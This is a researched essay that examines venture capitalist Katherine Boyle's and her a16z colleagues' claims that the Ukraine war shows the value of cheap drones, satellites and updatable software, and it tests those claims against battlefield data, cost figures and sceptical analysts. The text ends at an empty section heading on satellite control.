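# Katherine Boyle on the Ukraine war as a lesson in software-defined and drone warfare

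## Katherine Boyle, her investment practice and the technology of the war

Katherine Boyle is an American venture capitalist and general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). She co-founded the firm's American Dynamism practice, which invests in companies that, in its words, support the national interest, with defense companies prominent among them. Since Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Boyle and her colleagues have pointed to the war as proof that cheap drones, commercial satellites and fast-changing software now matter in combat, and they want the Pentagon to buy more of these technologies from startups. Boyle mostly makes the general case, while other people at the firm provide much of the detailed battlefield analysis.

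### From the Washington Post to Anduril

Boyle was a journalist before she became an investor. She was a general assignment reporter in the Style section of The Washington Post from 2010 to early 2014, and she said on Acquired's *Investing in American Dynamism (with Katherine Boyle)* (2022) that she left because she was convinced the paper was about to fire her. After earning an MBA at Stanford and working at the venture firm Founders Fund, she moved to General Catalyst, where she co-led the team that invested in companies at their very start. While there, according to Aleph's *Andreessen GP Katherine Boyle on the Battle for America's Future* (2025), she backed the first funding rounds of Vannevar Labs, which builds tools for intelligence work, and Anduril Industries, which makes drones, sensors and the software that connects them. Anduril has since become the best-known of the new American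 defense companies, and Boyle's reputation rests partly on having invested in it early.

She joined a16z in 2021. The firm's current profile, *Katherine Boyle*, lists three board seats at young industrial companies: Apex Space (satellite bodies), Hadrian Automation (automated factories for aerospace and defense parts) and Northwood Space (ground stations for satellites). She is also a non-voting board observer at Saronic Technologies, which builds uncrewed boats, and Castelion, which is developing hypersonic missiles. Several of these companies stand to gain if the Pentagon adopts her view of the war, which is relevant when weighing what she says about it.

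### The launch and the invasion

Boyle's thesis predates the war. In late 2021, during the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual gathering of officials and contractors in California, she tweeted that time was "running out" with Silicon Valley. Boyle (2023) explained in *How to Win the Fight for America* that she meant startups would give up on defense unless the Pentagon fixed the way it buys. On 14 January 2022 she published *Building American Dynamism* (Boyle, 2022), a broad essay about national decline that gave the practice its name. She argued that technology companies were propping up institutions that had failed during the pandemic and in the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and that startups should now take on problems from national security to housing and schools. She was more hopeful about the Pentagon than in her tweet, writing that procurement changes were already speeding up purchases.

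Defense was one of nine fields that Ulevitch and Boyle (2022) named in *Investing in American Dynamism*, the note that announced the practice the same day. Others included education and transportation. David Ulevitch, Boyle's partner at the firm, had been investing in defense there before she arrived, and the portfolio already held Anduril, along with Shield AI and Skydio, which both make drones. Ulevitch and Boyle (2025) reported in *From Thesis to Meme to Fund* that the practice had a dedicated fund of $600 million by March 2025.

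Boyle has said more than once that Russia invaded three weeks after the launch, including to Aleph in January 2025 and in an interview at a Wall Street Journal event that a16z (2026) posted in February 2026. The essay is dated 14 January, 41 days before the invasion on 24 February, so the gap was almost six weeks. The error is small and doesn't change the order of events, but it makes the launch sound more like a forecast of the war than it was. The essay mentions neither Ukraine nor Russia. In June 2022, more than three months into the fighting, the hosts of Acquired asked Boyle why the moment was right for such a practice. She said it had a lot to do with COVID, then talked about the kind of people now founding companies.

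The war became central to Boyle's account later. At a conference in October 2024, she said "the war in Ukraine changed everything" about how young people see the Defense Department's work (Mathews, 2024, *Andreessen Horowitz defense tech investor Katherine Boyle says 'Ukraine changed everything'*). She also recalled getting "laughed out of rooms" when she asked whether companies were selling to the military. On her telling, the invasion produced founders and investors who were willing to act on a thesis that predated it.

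### Project Maven

Boyle often cites Google's withdrawal from Project Maven to show how far Silicon Valley had drifted from the military. Maven is a Pentagon program, launched in April 2017, to apply artificial intelligence to targeting and logistics, according to Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about it, told the Carnegie Endowment that officials wanted an AI project because they feared one day having to face China, after years of fighting enemies they considered unsophisticated. Google took on part of the work, with software meant to pick out objects in drone footage so that analysts would no longer have to watch every hour of it. Once word spread inside the company, several thousand employees signed a letter of protest in the spring of 2018 and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not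 renew the contract.

Boyle told Aleph that the dispute peaked in 2017, when Google's employees "stormed out", and that this was the impetus for Anduril. But the open protest came in 2018, mainly as a petition, and Anduril's founders had set up the company in 2017. The dispute therefore cannot have been the reason for founding Anduril, though it may well have helped the company recruit engineers and explain why it existed.

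The estrangement between Washington and the technology industry began before Maven. In a 2025 podcast, a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen spoke of people in Washington who had spent 20 years making a point of how much they hated the industry. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quoted his remark in an account of the distrust between the two sides, and reported that people on both sides already thought it urgent to mend the breach by the early 2000s. The two sides had previously had a long partnership. In the interview that a16z posted, Boyle pointed out that in 1956 the arms maker Lockheed employed several times as many people in Silicon Valley as Hewlett-Packard did. Google has returned to military work, which Boyle welcomes.

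### The machines and the vocabulary

The word "drone" covers machines that have little in common except that they carry no pilot. The simplest is the small quadcopter, a camera on four rotors of the kind hobbyists and wedding photographers buy, very often from the Chinese company DJI. Soldiers use it to watch the front, correct artillery fire and drop grenades. It can hover, and it can be used again if it survives the flight.

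The pilot of an FPV ("first-person view") drone wears goggles that show the picture from the drone's camera, and usually steers the drone, with its explosive charge, into a vehicle, a dugout or a man. Chiu (2026), in *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*, reported the kind of strike that makes these weapons famous. The price ratio in the headline is real but overstates the drone's cost advantage, because it leaves out the drones that missed, the crew and everything else needed to get one $400 drone to a helicopter. A newer, related type is the interceptor, a small drone that hunts other drones. The Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, puts the price of those it funds at under $2,000 each, according to Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*.

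Long-range attack drones are more like slow, cheap cruise missiles. Each is a small one-way aircraft that carries a warhead hundreds of kilometers or more, typically toward coordinates its crew enters before launch. Russia's main type is the Geran, which began as a version of the Iranian Shahed and now comes with either a propeller or a jet engine. Ukraine builds its own designs and uses them to attack refineries, airfields and factories deep inside Russia. The sea drone is the naval equivalent, a low, fast, uncrewed boat full of explosives, which an operator steers from far away by camera and satellite link. Ukraine, which has hardly any navy, has used them to sink and damage ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Saronic's vessels, which can carry munitions or other loads, are in the same broad category.

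All of this depends on communication and on knowing where the enemy is. Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, uses thousands of small satellites in low orbit. A portable terminal gives a unit broadband where the phone network no longer works, and commanders use it to pass orders and share live drone video. Private companies also sell pictures of the ground taken from orbit, so a country without its own spy satellites can still watch an army assemble. Some of their satellites carry radar, which works at night and through cloud.

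Targeting software puts drone video, satellite pictures, intercepted radio signals and soldiers' reports on one map, flags likely targets and passes their positions to whoever can hit them. Maven is the American example. Simpler software runs on the drone itself and holds it on its target over the last stretch of the flight, when the pilot has lost the signal.

Pilots often lose the signal because both armies use electronic warfare to jam or deceive the other side's radios, satellite navigation and sensors. A jammer floods a frequency with noise, so that the drone cannot receive its pilot's commands or determine its position. A spoofer sends the drone a false position. Drone makers respond with new frequencies, software that navigates using camera images, or a thin optical fiber that unspools behind the drone and carries a signal that radio jammers cannot block. The other side then adapts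 to these changes.

Software-defined warfare, a phrase that gets most of its meaning from that contest, is the idea that a weapon's value lies mainly in software that its makers can update quickly, while the hardware is cheap and replaceable. In Pentagon usage, a weapon or vehicle is "attritable" if it is cheap enough to lose in large numbers, while an "exquisite" system is a costly, complex platform that a country builds in small numbers over many years, such as an aircraft carrier or a stealth bomber. Boyle uses the two words as opposites and says her firm invests in attritable systems.

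A prime is one of the few large contractors, such as Lockheed Martin, that hold most major US weapons contracts. A program of record is a weapons program with its own continuing line in the Pentagon's budget, which gives a startup a steady customer rather than a trial order.

### The war in late 2026

The fighting is well into its fifth year, and the front hardly moves. Cole (2026), in *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted*, compared maps from May and November and found little change, although Ukrainian counterattacks had won back some ground around Kupyansk and Lyman, and Russia had lost more territory than it gained in the autumn. Cole put Russia's losses in October at a record 54,000 troops. Talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November led to a prisoner exchange but no political progress. Moscow still demands that Ukraine withdraw from the Donbas region, including parts that Russian forces have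 not been able to take. Volodymyr Zelensky is ready to freeze the war along the present line, an offer he has made before, as Zoria (2026) noted in *Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands*. European, Ukrainian and American officials met online on 4 December to prepare another round of talks, but Fenbert (2026), in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*, reported that no date had been set and that Russia had struck Kyiv every day for the past week.

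Drone production, meanwhile, has reached a scale that would have sounded absurd in 2022. Zelensky said in July that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and is aiming for 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. Most of these are probably FPVs, though estimates for that type alone vary a good deal. Zakharchenko (2026), in *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production*, gave an expected 6 to 7 million for 2026, while RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, published in late November, put it at 8 to 9 million. The direction is not in doubt. Ukraine's defense ministry says that its procurement agency ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and that deliveries rose almost 3.7 times. (The headline over Powers's report turned this into a 370% jump in production.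 The figure describes deliveries to one agency, and growth to 3.7 times the old level is a rise of 270%.)

On paper, Russia is keeping pace. *America should work fast and establish drone dominance* (2026), a Washington Examiner editorial, reports that Ukrainian military intelligence believes Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPVs this year. It also cites Vladimir Putin's claim of 1.4 million drones for 2024. The 7.3 million figure is an enemy's estimate of a plan, so it deserves some caution. Katola's *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026) cites the same agency as reporting an order of more than 100,000 long-range drones this year. That fits the monthly output of 10,000 in NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*, but both numbers come from one source, so they do not confirm each other.

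Launches are easier to count than factory output. Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, counted 6,421 long-range drones launched by Russia in November, about 44% of them jet-powered. Ukraine brought down roughly 82% of the total, leaving more than 1,100 that it did not stop.

Ukraine now sends more drones into Russia than Russia sends into Ukraine, if Moscow's numbers are anywhere near right. Russia's defense ministry said it shot down about 15,800 Ukrainian drones in November and more than 122,000 since January, according to Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026). The daily average rose from 118 at the start of the year to more than 500. The ministry publishes only the number of drones it says it destroyed, and it has good reason to inflate that number. Some drones clearly do get through, since the November strikes affected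 around 60% of Russia's oil refining capacity, according to Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026), although "affected" can mean anything from a brief stoppage to a burned-out plant.

The Washington Examiner cites a 2025 estimate that US factories could make 100,000 drones a year, which is less than Ukraine makes in four days by Zelensky's figure.

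## What Boyle and her colleagues say the war showed

Boyle argues mostly that the invasion changed how engineers, founders and investors see defense work. She has made that point since 2022 with little reference to events at the front. Her colleagues have discussed the fighting itself, first in an April 2023 essay and then after Ukraine's raid on Russian bomber bases in June 2025.

### A change of mind about weapons

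When the hosts of Acquired asked Boyle in June 2022 what made the American way worth funding, she talked about Anduril. She said her investment in its first round had been unpopular because people in San Francisco wanted nothing to do with defense. Now, when people discussed the company, "all they can talk about is Ukraine". She said they saw one country invading another in a war unlike any since World War II, and had come to think that the United States needed contractors with modern technology, not ones built in the 1920s. Boyle said it was painful to be right about this. She did not discuss how Ukraine was fighting, and brought up the war because it had made a weapons company respectable.

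She made the same point more grandly on 15 November 2023, in a speech at a defense investors' summit in Washington that The Free Press later published (Boyle sits on its board, according to the Shawn Ryan Show's *America's Defense Tech Renaissance*). The invasion, she said, had overtaken her 2021 warning that time was running out with Silicon Valley, because nobody could go on treating defense technology as a theoretical debate: "History had begun again." But her warning had been about slow procurement, and an invasion does not by itself make the Pentagon sign contracts any faster. The war gave startups a reason to want defense work, but it was still unclear whether they could earn enough from it to stay in business.

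Most of that speech was about American morale, with passages on TikTok, fentanyl, crime and the decline of patriotism. Boyle said that if the country lost what she called the silent war over its ideals, the cause would be self-doubt, not a lack of know-how to build missiles, hypersonic weapons and drone swarms. Her argument implies that the weapons are the easier part of the problem, which is a striking view for someone who invests in them.

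In October 2024, at the Fortune conference that Mathews covered, Boyle said the founders she spoke to were motivated by national security and by deterring war. She added that one company had said Xi Jinping was setting its product strategy. The war in Ukraine may have drawn such founders into defense, but at least some of them are building for a war with China. Boyle argued that the United States has to persuade its best engineers to work on weapons, while Russia and China, as dictatorships, can force theirs to. Without those engineers, she said, the United States would "lose the battle of the future". Asked about the ethics of such work, she said the new technology lets the military do less harm to civilians.

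Her most concrete evidence is a story about Castelion, the hypersonic missile company. In the Wall Street Journal interview that a16z posted in February 2026, Boyle said that a few years earlier an investment of that kind would have got her thrown out of the room. When the firm invested in 2023, nobody complained. She also said that every venture firm in Silicon Valley now puts money into defense and aerospace, which is surely an exaggeration, though more of them do than before.

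The war probably sped up a change that was already under way, though how much of the change it caused is harder to say. Boyle's evidence comes from her own conversations, many of them with founders who want funding from a defense investor and so have good reason to sound patriotic. She also gave a16z's audience two other explanations. SpaceX and Palantir, the data analysis company, had trained a generation of engineers who already knew how to work with the government, and people in Silicon Valley copy each other, so one firm's investment brings in the next.

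### The 2023 essay

The team's fullest technical reading of the war, *How the U.S. Can Rewire the Pentagon for a New Era* (Smith and Ulevitch, 2023), appeared on 28 April 2023, fourteen months into the war. Porter Smith, then a deal partner at the firm, had flown Apache attack helicopters during ten years in the military and had researched autonomous systems for the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. His co-author, David Ulevitch, had founded an internet security company before he became an investor. They predicted that the winner of the next big war would resemble a distributed computer, with large numbers of fairly cheap machines collecting data, sharing it and acting on it. They drew seven recommendations from this prediction, all borrowed from how technology companies build software.

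Smith and Ulevitch wanted the Pentagon to think of most weapons the way engineers think of servers in a modern data center, as interchangeable endpoints of a network that it can lose and replace. No single server matters much, because the software can run on any of them and moves elsewhere when one fails. Engineers say they now treat servers as cattle rather than pets.

They pointed to Ukraine, where soldiers at the lowest levels were using modified quadcopters to scout, direct artillery and attack. Other drones were themselves munitions and hit individual tanks. By their account, a massed attack by sea drones had heavily damaged the Admiral Makarov, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The Ukrainians were also 3D-printing drones and medical equipment, which Smith and Ulevitch took as an early sign that an army could rebuild parts of itself during a campaign. They thought this would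 matter even more in the Pacific, where supply lines could run for thousands of miles.

This is the best supported of their ideas, and Ukraine's annual output of millions of drones has strengthened it since. Their American comparison is weaker. They noted that a B-21 stealth bomber costs about $700 million, 140 times the inflation-adjusted price of a World War II B-24. But one B-21 with guided weapons can do work that once took whole formations of B-24s, so the price of an aircraft is a poor measure of what it costs to destroy a target.

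Cheap machines from many makers are of limited use if they cannot work together. Smith and Ulevitch therefore argued that the Pentagon should own the interfaces of its weapons, the rules for how components connect. A startup could then offer a better sensor or radio for an existing aircraft without depending on the prime contractor that built it. Their model was Have Blue, the prototype for the first stealth aircraft. Lockheed's engineers assembled it partly from existing parts, taking the engines from the F-5, the flight control computer from the F-16 and the navigation system from the B-52. The two Have Blue aircraft cost $30 million together.

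For data such as an F-16's radar images and an Apache's infrared video, which come in different formats, Boyle and her colleagues preferred translation software to a single compulsory format, which might shut out later inventions. They cited STITCHES, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. It looks for a chain of existing translations between two systems so that neither has to change, much as an English speaker and an Arabic speaker can talk through a friend who speaks French with both.

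Phones and Teslas receive new software all the time, but any change to an American weapon must first pass exhaustive tests and certification, and the Pentagon budgets for upgrades on multi-year hardware schedules. Smith and Ulevitch proposed automating more of the tests. They also suggested separate rules for installing new software and for switching on a function already installed, so that the second could be approved faster.

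They gave no Ukrainian example for any of these three ideas, but the case they cited for remote updates shows why the speed of testing matters. In 2022 Russian forces began jamming Starlink terminals in Ukraine. SpaceX engineers on another continent worked out the type of jamming, changed the software and sent the update to the terminals remotely. The soldiers kept the same equipment, and no technician had to visit the front. With an older military radio, a comparable repair might have meant recalling the sets and replacing a part.

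Smith and Ulevitch called this capability unprecedented in modern war. It is their clearest example of software-defined warfare, because the same terminal became a better weapon without returning to the factory, though they do not say how long the repair took. They passed over the limits of this approach. Software can change how a terminal uses its antenna and frequencies, but it cannot give the terminal more power or a frequency that its hardware does not support. When jamming got bad enough, drone makers changed their hardware and used optical fiber. SpaceX could also act quickly partly because Starlink was its own commercial product, so its engineers could update the terminals without military certification.

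Smith and Ulevitch also predicted a change to the "kill chain", the military's term for the steps from finding a target to destroying it. A break in one link stops the whole sequence. They expected "kill webs" to replace it, in which many sensors and weapons share a network and any of them can take over the next step. They thought tactics would then change within days or hours. Monocle's *The new space race*, published about four and a half years into the war, describes a kill web already in use. Sensors detect an enemy, AI software plans an attack, a person approves it, a drone strikes and a sensor confirms the result.

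Their sixth idea was that a network should have no single point whose loss brings down the rest. They named the Moskva, which they called a $750 million destroyer though it was a cruiser, and the A-50U, a $330 million radar aircraft. The Moskva's radar had protected the whole Black Sea Fleet, so its loss left many ships without that cover. This supports their warning against relying on a few expensive platforms, but it does little to support the case for drones and software, because two Ukrainian Neptune anti-ship missiles sank the ship in April 2022. Navies have feared such missiles for half a century, and a state with a conventional arms industry can build them without venture capital.

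Starlink was their example of a better design. It had more than 3,500 satellites in low orbit at the time, and a terminal that loses contact with one can use another. An enemy would have to destroy a great many satellites to shut down the network.

The last recommendation concerned procurement officials. Smith and Ulevitch argued that an official who picks an untested startup takes a personal risk for no reward, while "no one gets fired" for choosing a prime contractor, even if the project runs late and over budget. They based this argument on the Pentagon's spending, not on the war. Their passages on interfaces, data formats and testing do not draw on the war either, so four of the seven ideas rest on American programs and software industry practice. Those four deal most directly with how the Pentagon buys and approves its weapons. Ukraine's experience supports the case for cheap machines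 and quick updates much more directly than it supports any particular procurement reform.

### Operation Spider's Web

a16z soon came to favor making the argument by comparing a drone's price with its target's. At its summit in the spring of 2025, Matt Cronin, a national security adviser at the firm, interviewed the heads of two of its portfolio companies, Shield AI and Skydio. The summary of *The Future of Drone Warfare* (Tseng, Bry and Cronin, 2025) lists $1,000 drones that take out $10 million tanks among their topics. This comparison, like the headline about the $400 drone and the helicopter, leaves out the drones that missed.

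Two months later Ukraine provided a much more dramatic case. On 1 June 2025 its security service attacked several air bases deep inside Russia with small drones hidden in wooden sheds on trucks. Russian civilians had driven the trucks into position without knowing what they carried. The sheds' roofs opened, and the drones flew out and struck bombers parked in the open.

In *To Prevent the Next Pearl Harbor, America Must Invest in Drone Defenses*, Cronin (2025) wrote that Ukraine's raid had crippled Russia's strategic bomber fleet and argued that American bases were just as exposed. He paired the raid with Israel's attack on Iran a few weeks later, in which small drones launched from nearby had disabled air defenses. As far as he could tell, the two countries had independently found the same gap in defenses designed to stop jets and missiles. American bombers also sit in the open, visible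 in public satellite images, and Cronin counted more than 350 drone incursions over US military bases in a year. He argued that it made no sense to spend billions on aircraft but refuse to spend a few million protecting them.

That argument is sound even if the raid did less damage than he implied. His colleagues Penny, Oliver and Chen (2026) wrote in *No Man Left Behind* that 117 drones had destroyed or damaged 41 strategic bombers and caused an estimated $7 billion in losses, in an operation that cost "in the thousands of dollars". The 41 aircraft and the $7 billion match what Ukraine's security service announced at the time, though its list included radar planes as well as bombers. Two American officials gave Reuters a much lower estimate that week, saying that up to 20 aircraft had been hit and about 10 destroyed. Ten would still be a serious loss, because Russia stopped building most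 of its bomber types decades ago, but most of the fleet would remain intact.

The cost figure is also too low. Penny and colleagues themselves price an FPV drone at $400 to $500, so 117 would cost about $47,000 to $58,500. A speaker at an event of the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2025), an American group that campaigns for missile defense, thought each drone in the raid had probably cost $1,000 to $1,200. At that price, the drones alone would have cost about $117,000 to $140,000, not counting the trucks, the sheds or the planners' pay. Even if the whole operation had cost several million dollars and destroyed only ten bombers, Ukraine would still have spent far less than the bombers were worth.

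In explaining the raid's success, Penny and colleagues stressed the technology, in particular guidance software that the Ukrainians had trained on Soviet aircraft in museums. The speaker at the Alliance's event gave much of the credit to intelligence. He said the Ukrainians knew that many of the planes stood fueled and loaded with cruise missiles for an attack on Ukraine that same day. The raid also depended on secrecy, which makes it hard to repeat against an enemy that has started to search trucks and cover its aircraft.

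The same essay reported that around Bakhmut and Avdiivka, a vehicle crossing open ground by day could expect an FPV drone strike within seconds, and that in places it became practically impossible to fetch the wounded. Ukrainian units responded by fitting stretcher frames to agricultural drones and sending remote-controlled ground vehicles to carry supplies and bring back the dead. On this basis, Penny and colleagues argued that the navigation and sensors that guide a bomb to its target can also guide a machine to an injured soldier, and that a democracy breaks its promise to a 19-year-old when it sends him where a machine could have gone.

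They described the conflict as an autonomous war that both sides had been fighting for three years, but most of their evidence is about less advanced, remotely operated machines. A pilot normally steers an FPV drone, and the ground vehicles at Bakhmut and Avdiivka had operators too. These machines keep their operators away from the greatest danger.

### What Boyle heard at the border

In the February 2026 interview posted by a16z, Boyle recalled traveling to Ukraine's border about a year and a half earlier with people from the US government to see how America was supporting operations. She asked a number of those closely involved which technology was most critical. Every one of them said Starlink, though she had expected them to say drones. They told her it was the most reliable thing they had and that they depended on it to survive another day.

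The answer fits what Smith and Ulevitch had written, since a drone that finds a target is of little use if nobody can report what it found. The scale of the service also supports the answer. Ukraine received more than 50,000 terminals in about three years, according to CSIS's *Extending the Battlespace to Space*, for hospitals and schools as well as the army. Still, Boyle was talking to people at the border who worked with the American aid effort, and a drone pilot at the front might have answered differently. She has also invested in SpaceX, so she had a financial reason to welcome the answer.

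Russian soldiers valued Starlink enough to acquire terminals illicitly, as CSIS noted. They lost the service on 1 February, and the host of a Lawfare discussion called the cutoff "something of a game changer". This is strong evidence for what Boyle heard. It also shows a weakness in the idea of a network without a single point of failure, because a company that controls thousands of satellites can cut an army off from all of them on the same day. Russia has begun to launch its own Rassvet satellites. Asked about competitors to Starlink, Boyle said that others could provide a backup, but that the Pentagon would go with whichever company kept delivering under attack.

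She then divided the war in two. The fighting on the ground, she said, was particular to a "Soviet war" between neighbors, with trenches and a brutality that reminded her of 1914, while the technology in the air and in space applied elsewhere, including to a possible conflict in the Pacific. She is more careful here than her colleagues usually are, because she concedes that much of what happens in Ukraine may not happen again in the same form. The division is also convenient for her, since her firm invests in the technology she considers transferable. Trenches and drones have shaped each other in Ukraine, so it isn't obvious that lessons from the drones apply without the trenches.

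Finally, Boyle predicted that the next war will be fought in space, and said the United States should prepare with attritable systems in orbit, offensive weapons and Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. She also made a more modest claim, that many of the firm's companies see the greatest need in the space infrastructure that supports armies on the ground. The war in Ukraine supports this claim well but her prediction much less, because the struggle over Starlink that her colleagues described took place on the ground, where Russian jammers tried to block the terminals.

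## Whether the fighting bears out that reading

Artillery caused about 80% of casualties at the start of the full-scale war, according to Euromaidan Press, and FPV drones have since overtaken it. Boyle's colleagues were right that cheap machines would matter. It is harder to tell how decisive the machines have been, because most of the figures come from the army that flies the drones or from analysts who depend on its cooperation.

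### The drones' share of Russian losses

One of the best-known estimates, by Watling and Reynolds, is that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. It appears in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, published in February 2025 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defense think tank. They visited five Ukrainian brigades and several assault units that winter, and they call the report field notes, not an academic study. Drones did most of the damage because Ukraine flew so many of them. The two also found that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPVs failed to reach their target, and that most of those that hit an armored vehicle failed to destroy it.

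The Australian Army Research Centre gives the same range for equipment and adds that drones supply 86% of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders. When a gun destroys a target using a drone's directions, the loss is attributed to the gun, so the drones' share understates their contribution.

Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, cites official Ukrainian figures for September 2026 of 46,230 Russians killed or permanently put out of action, 32,739 of them (about 70%) by drones. The Kyiv Independent has also put drones' share of battlefield casualties at around 80%. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports a figure of 95% from Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defense minister, but he was referring to strikes, many of which achieve little.

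Ukrainian units upload video of each hit to DELTA, the software in which the armed forces pool drone footage, satellite feeds and reports from the front. Specialists at Brave1, the government's defense technology program, then check it. The video makes it hard to invent a hit, but units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for new equipment, so they have an incentive to film and claim what they can. Mortar shells don't carry cameras, so the count may favor drones over artillery.

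More drone hits have not meant proportionally more Russian casualties. Ukraine recorded about 105,800 drone hits in January and 257,264 in October, according to Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives 29,572 casualties for January and 27,829 for the first 25 days of October, a pace of about 34,500 for the whole month. At that pace, casualties rose by about 17% between the two months, while hits rose by more than 140%. Some of the extra hits fell on vehicles, equipment and other drones. By 22 October, Ukraine had hit 408,000 Russian drones this year, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine's Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026).

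Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubted early on that any of this amounted to a revolution. In *Back in the Trenches* (2023), an essay for Foreign Affairs, he argued that both armies had adapted to the new weapons with countermeasures that reduced their net effect. Tank losses in Ukraine were heavy, but in 1943 Germany and the Soviet Union each lost more tanks than they had owned at the start of the year. In a shorter version of the essay, Biddle (2023) accepted that armies must keep changing and objected only to the claim that they need a dramatic break with the past. Stacie Pettyjohn came to a similar view in *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a study for CNAS, a Washington think tank. She found that Ukraine kept innovating faster than Russia with commercial technology, but that Russia kept catching up.

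Biddle's view that tactics have changed only by degrees has aged badly. Rushton quotes a Ukrainian military spokesman as saying that the zone in which drones can find and kill almost anything now reaches 20 kilometers, and that Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults. Massing troops and tanks, the old way to break a line, has become much harder. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* notes that an attacker may lose the engineering vehicles it needs to clear a path before they get near the front.

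His case looks stronger on the course of the war. The front barely moves, as in 2023, and CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* argues that this is not a drone war, because drones have complemented artillery, tanks and infantry without replacing them. Attrition could still change that. CSIS estimated in July that Russia was losing nearly eight soldiers for each one Ukraine lost, up from two or three for much of the war, and attributed much of this to drones. NV's *Ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses at nearly 8-to-1, CSIS says* (2026) adds that Russia was losing more than 30,000 men a month and recruiting roughly 27,000. If those estimates are right and the gap persists, drones may yet decide the war by exhausting one side. That would be slower and bloodier than comparing the prices of a drone and a tank suggests.

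### What a hit costs

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept his own statistics during six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. In Jajcay (2025), *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, 43% of sorties ended with the charge exploding on the intended target. Each sortie used about $500 of materiel, so the cost per hit was:

$500 ÷ 0.43 ≈ $1,160

Faults grounded about a quarter of the drones. If the team had thrown all of those away, the figure would be nearer $1,550, but it salvaged parts. The success rate falls to between 20 and 30% if it includes missions the team had to refuse because of weather, faults or jamming, but a refused mission doesn't use up a drone.

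Most of the targets had already been hit by a mortar or by a bomb dropped from a reusable drone. Less than 10% of missions delivered a precise strike that no other weapon could have made. If the share was 5%, each such strike cost $10,000. A mortar shell costs less than $100, so the team could have bought at least eleven shells for the price of one FPV hit. Jajcay could not remember striking anything beyond mortar range. He gives no hit rate for mortars, so the comparison is incomplete. In a later piece, he acknowledged that mortars struggle against moving vehicles and men in bunkers, where an FPV can be devastating.

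This is one team's record, and the equipment has improved since. Even so, $10,000 would be a bargain for destroying a tank. But the a16z summit's comparison of a $1,000 drone with a $10 million tank is not typical, because Russia now sends few tanks forward and most of what an FPV drone hits is worth much less.

### Guidance, targeting software and the reply to both

Enemy jamming brought down 31% of the team's sorties, more than any other cause Jajcay measured. The software remedy is automatic terminal guidance, which, after the radio link fails, keeps a drone on a target the pilot has already chosen.

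His numbers give a rough upper limit on what such guidance could have added. If it had saved every sortie lost to Russian jammers, and all of those had then hit, the success rate would have risen from 43% to 74%. A guidance module that effective would have paid for itself at any price up to about $360 per drone. The real gain would be smaller, because some drones lose contact before the pilot has seen a target, and software can't fix a dead battery or a warhead that fails to explode.

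In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS gave a far more impressive figure, writing that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. That appears to be an estimate rather than a trial result, and much of the improvement comes from the low starting point. For a team that already hits 43% of the time, reaching 70–80% would be less than a doubling.

Manufacturers' claims deserve more suspicion. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk (2026), in *Inside Ukraine's Battlefield Innovation Loop*, warn that "tested in Ukraine" has become a vague marketing label. It can mean months of use and repair with frontline units under Russian jamming, or one flight in a field outside Lviv and a photograph with an officer. The two work at the Snake Island Institute, a defense research center in Kyiv.

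The value of targeting software is even harder to measure. Ukraine's Avengers system, which detects targets in drone video, analyzes more than 100,000 video streams a month, and its developers train new models on about five million labeled battlefield images. Britain and Denmark have both signed agreements for access to the training platform, and 92 British companies applied for the 12 places, as Averre reported. Allies plainly want the data, but none of this shows how often the software finds something a tired analyst would have missed, or how often it is wrong. DELTA's value is easier to see, because commanders and manufacturers can learn from its records which weapons work and change their orders or designs.

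An advantage in any of these technologies tends to be brief. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk say that, in good conditions, a soldier can send a manufacturer a 15-second video of a failure and have a patch or a modified part within days. Russia adapts too. By July 2025 its fiber-optic drones were threatening all the roads into Pokrovsk and Kostyantynivka, according to a Ukrainian official cited by the Institute for the Study of War, at a time when Ukrainian units were chronically short of them. These drones are controlled through a cable, so updating a jammer's software does not help against them. Russia's Rubicon drone units have also targeted the places from which Ukrainian pilots fly, which CSIS describes as the units' main tactical focus.

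A fiber-optic drone can fly where a radio model can't, but one with 10 kilometers of cable cost about twice as much when Jajcay was writing. If the cable had saved every sortie that his team lost to jamming or interference, and all of these had hit, the success rate would have reached about 80%, but each hit would have cost $1,250, slightly more than before.

A military that bought many drones and relied on software updates alone to keep them useful would probably end up with a stockpile of obsolete ones.

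### Who can switch off the satellites

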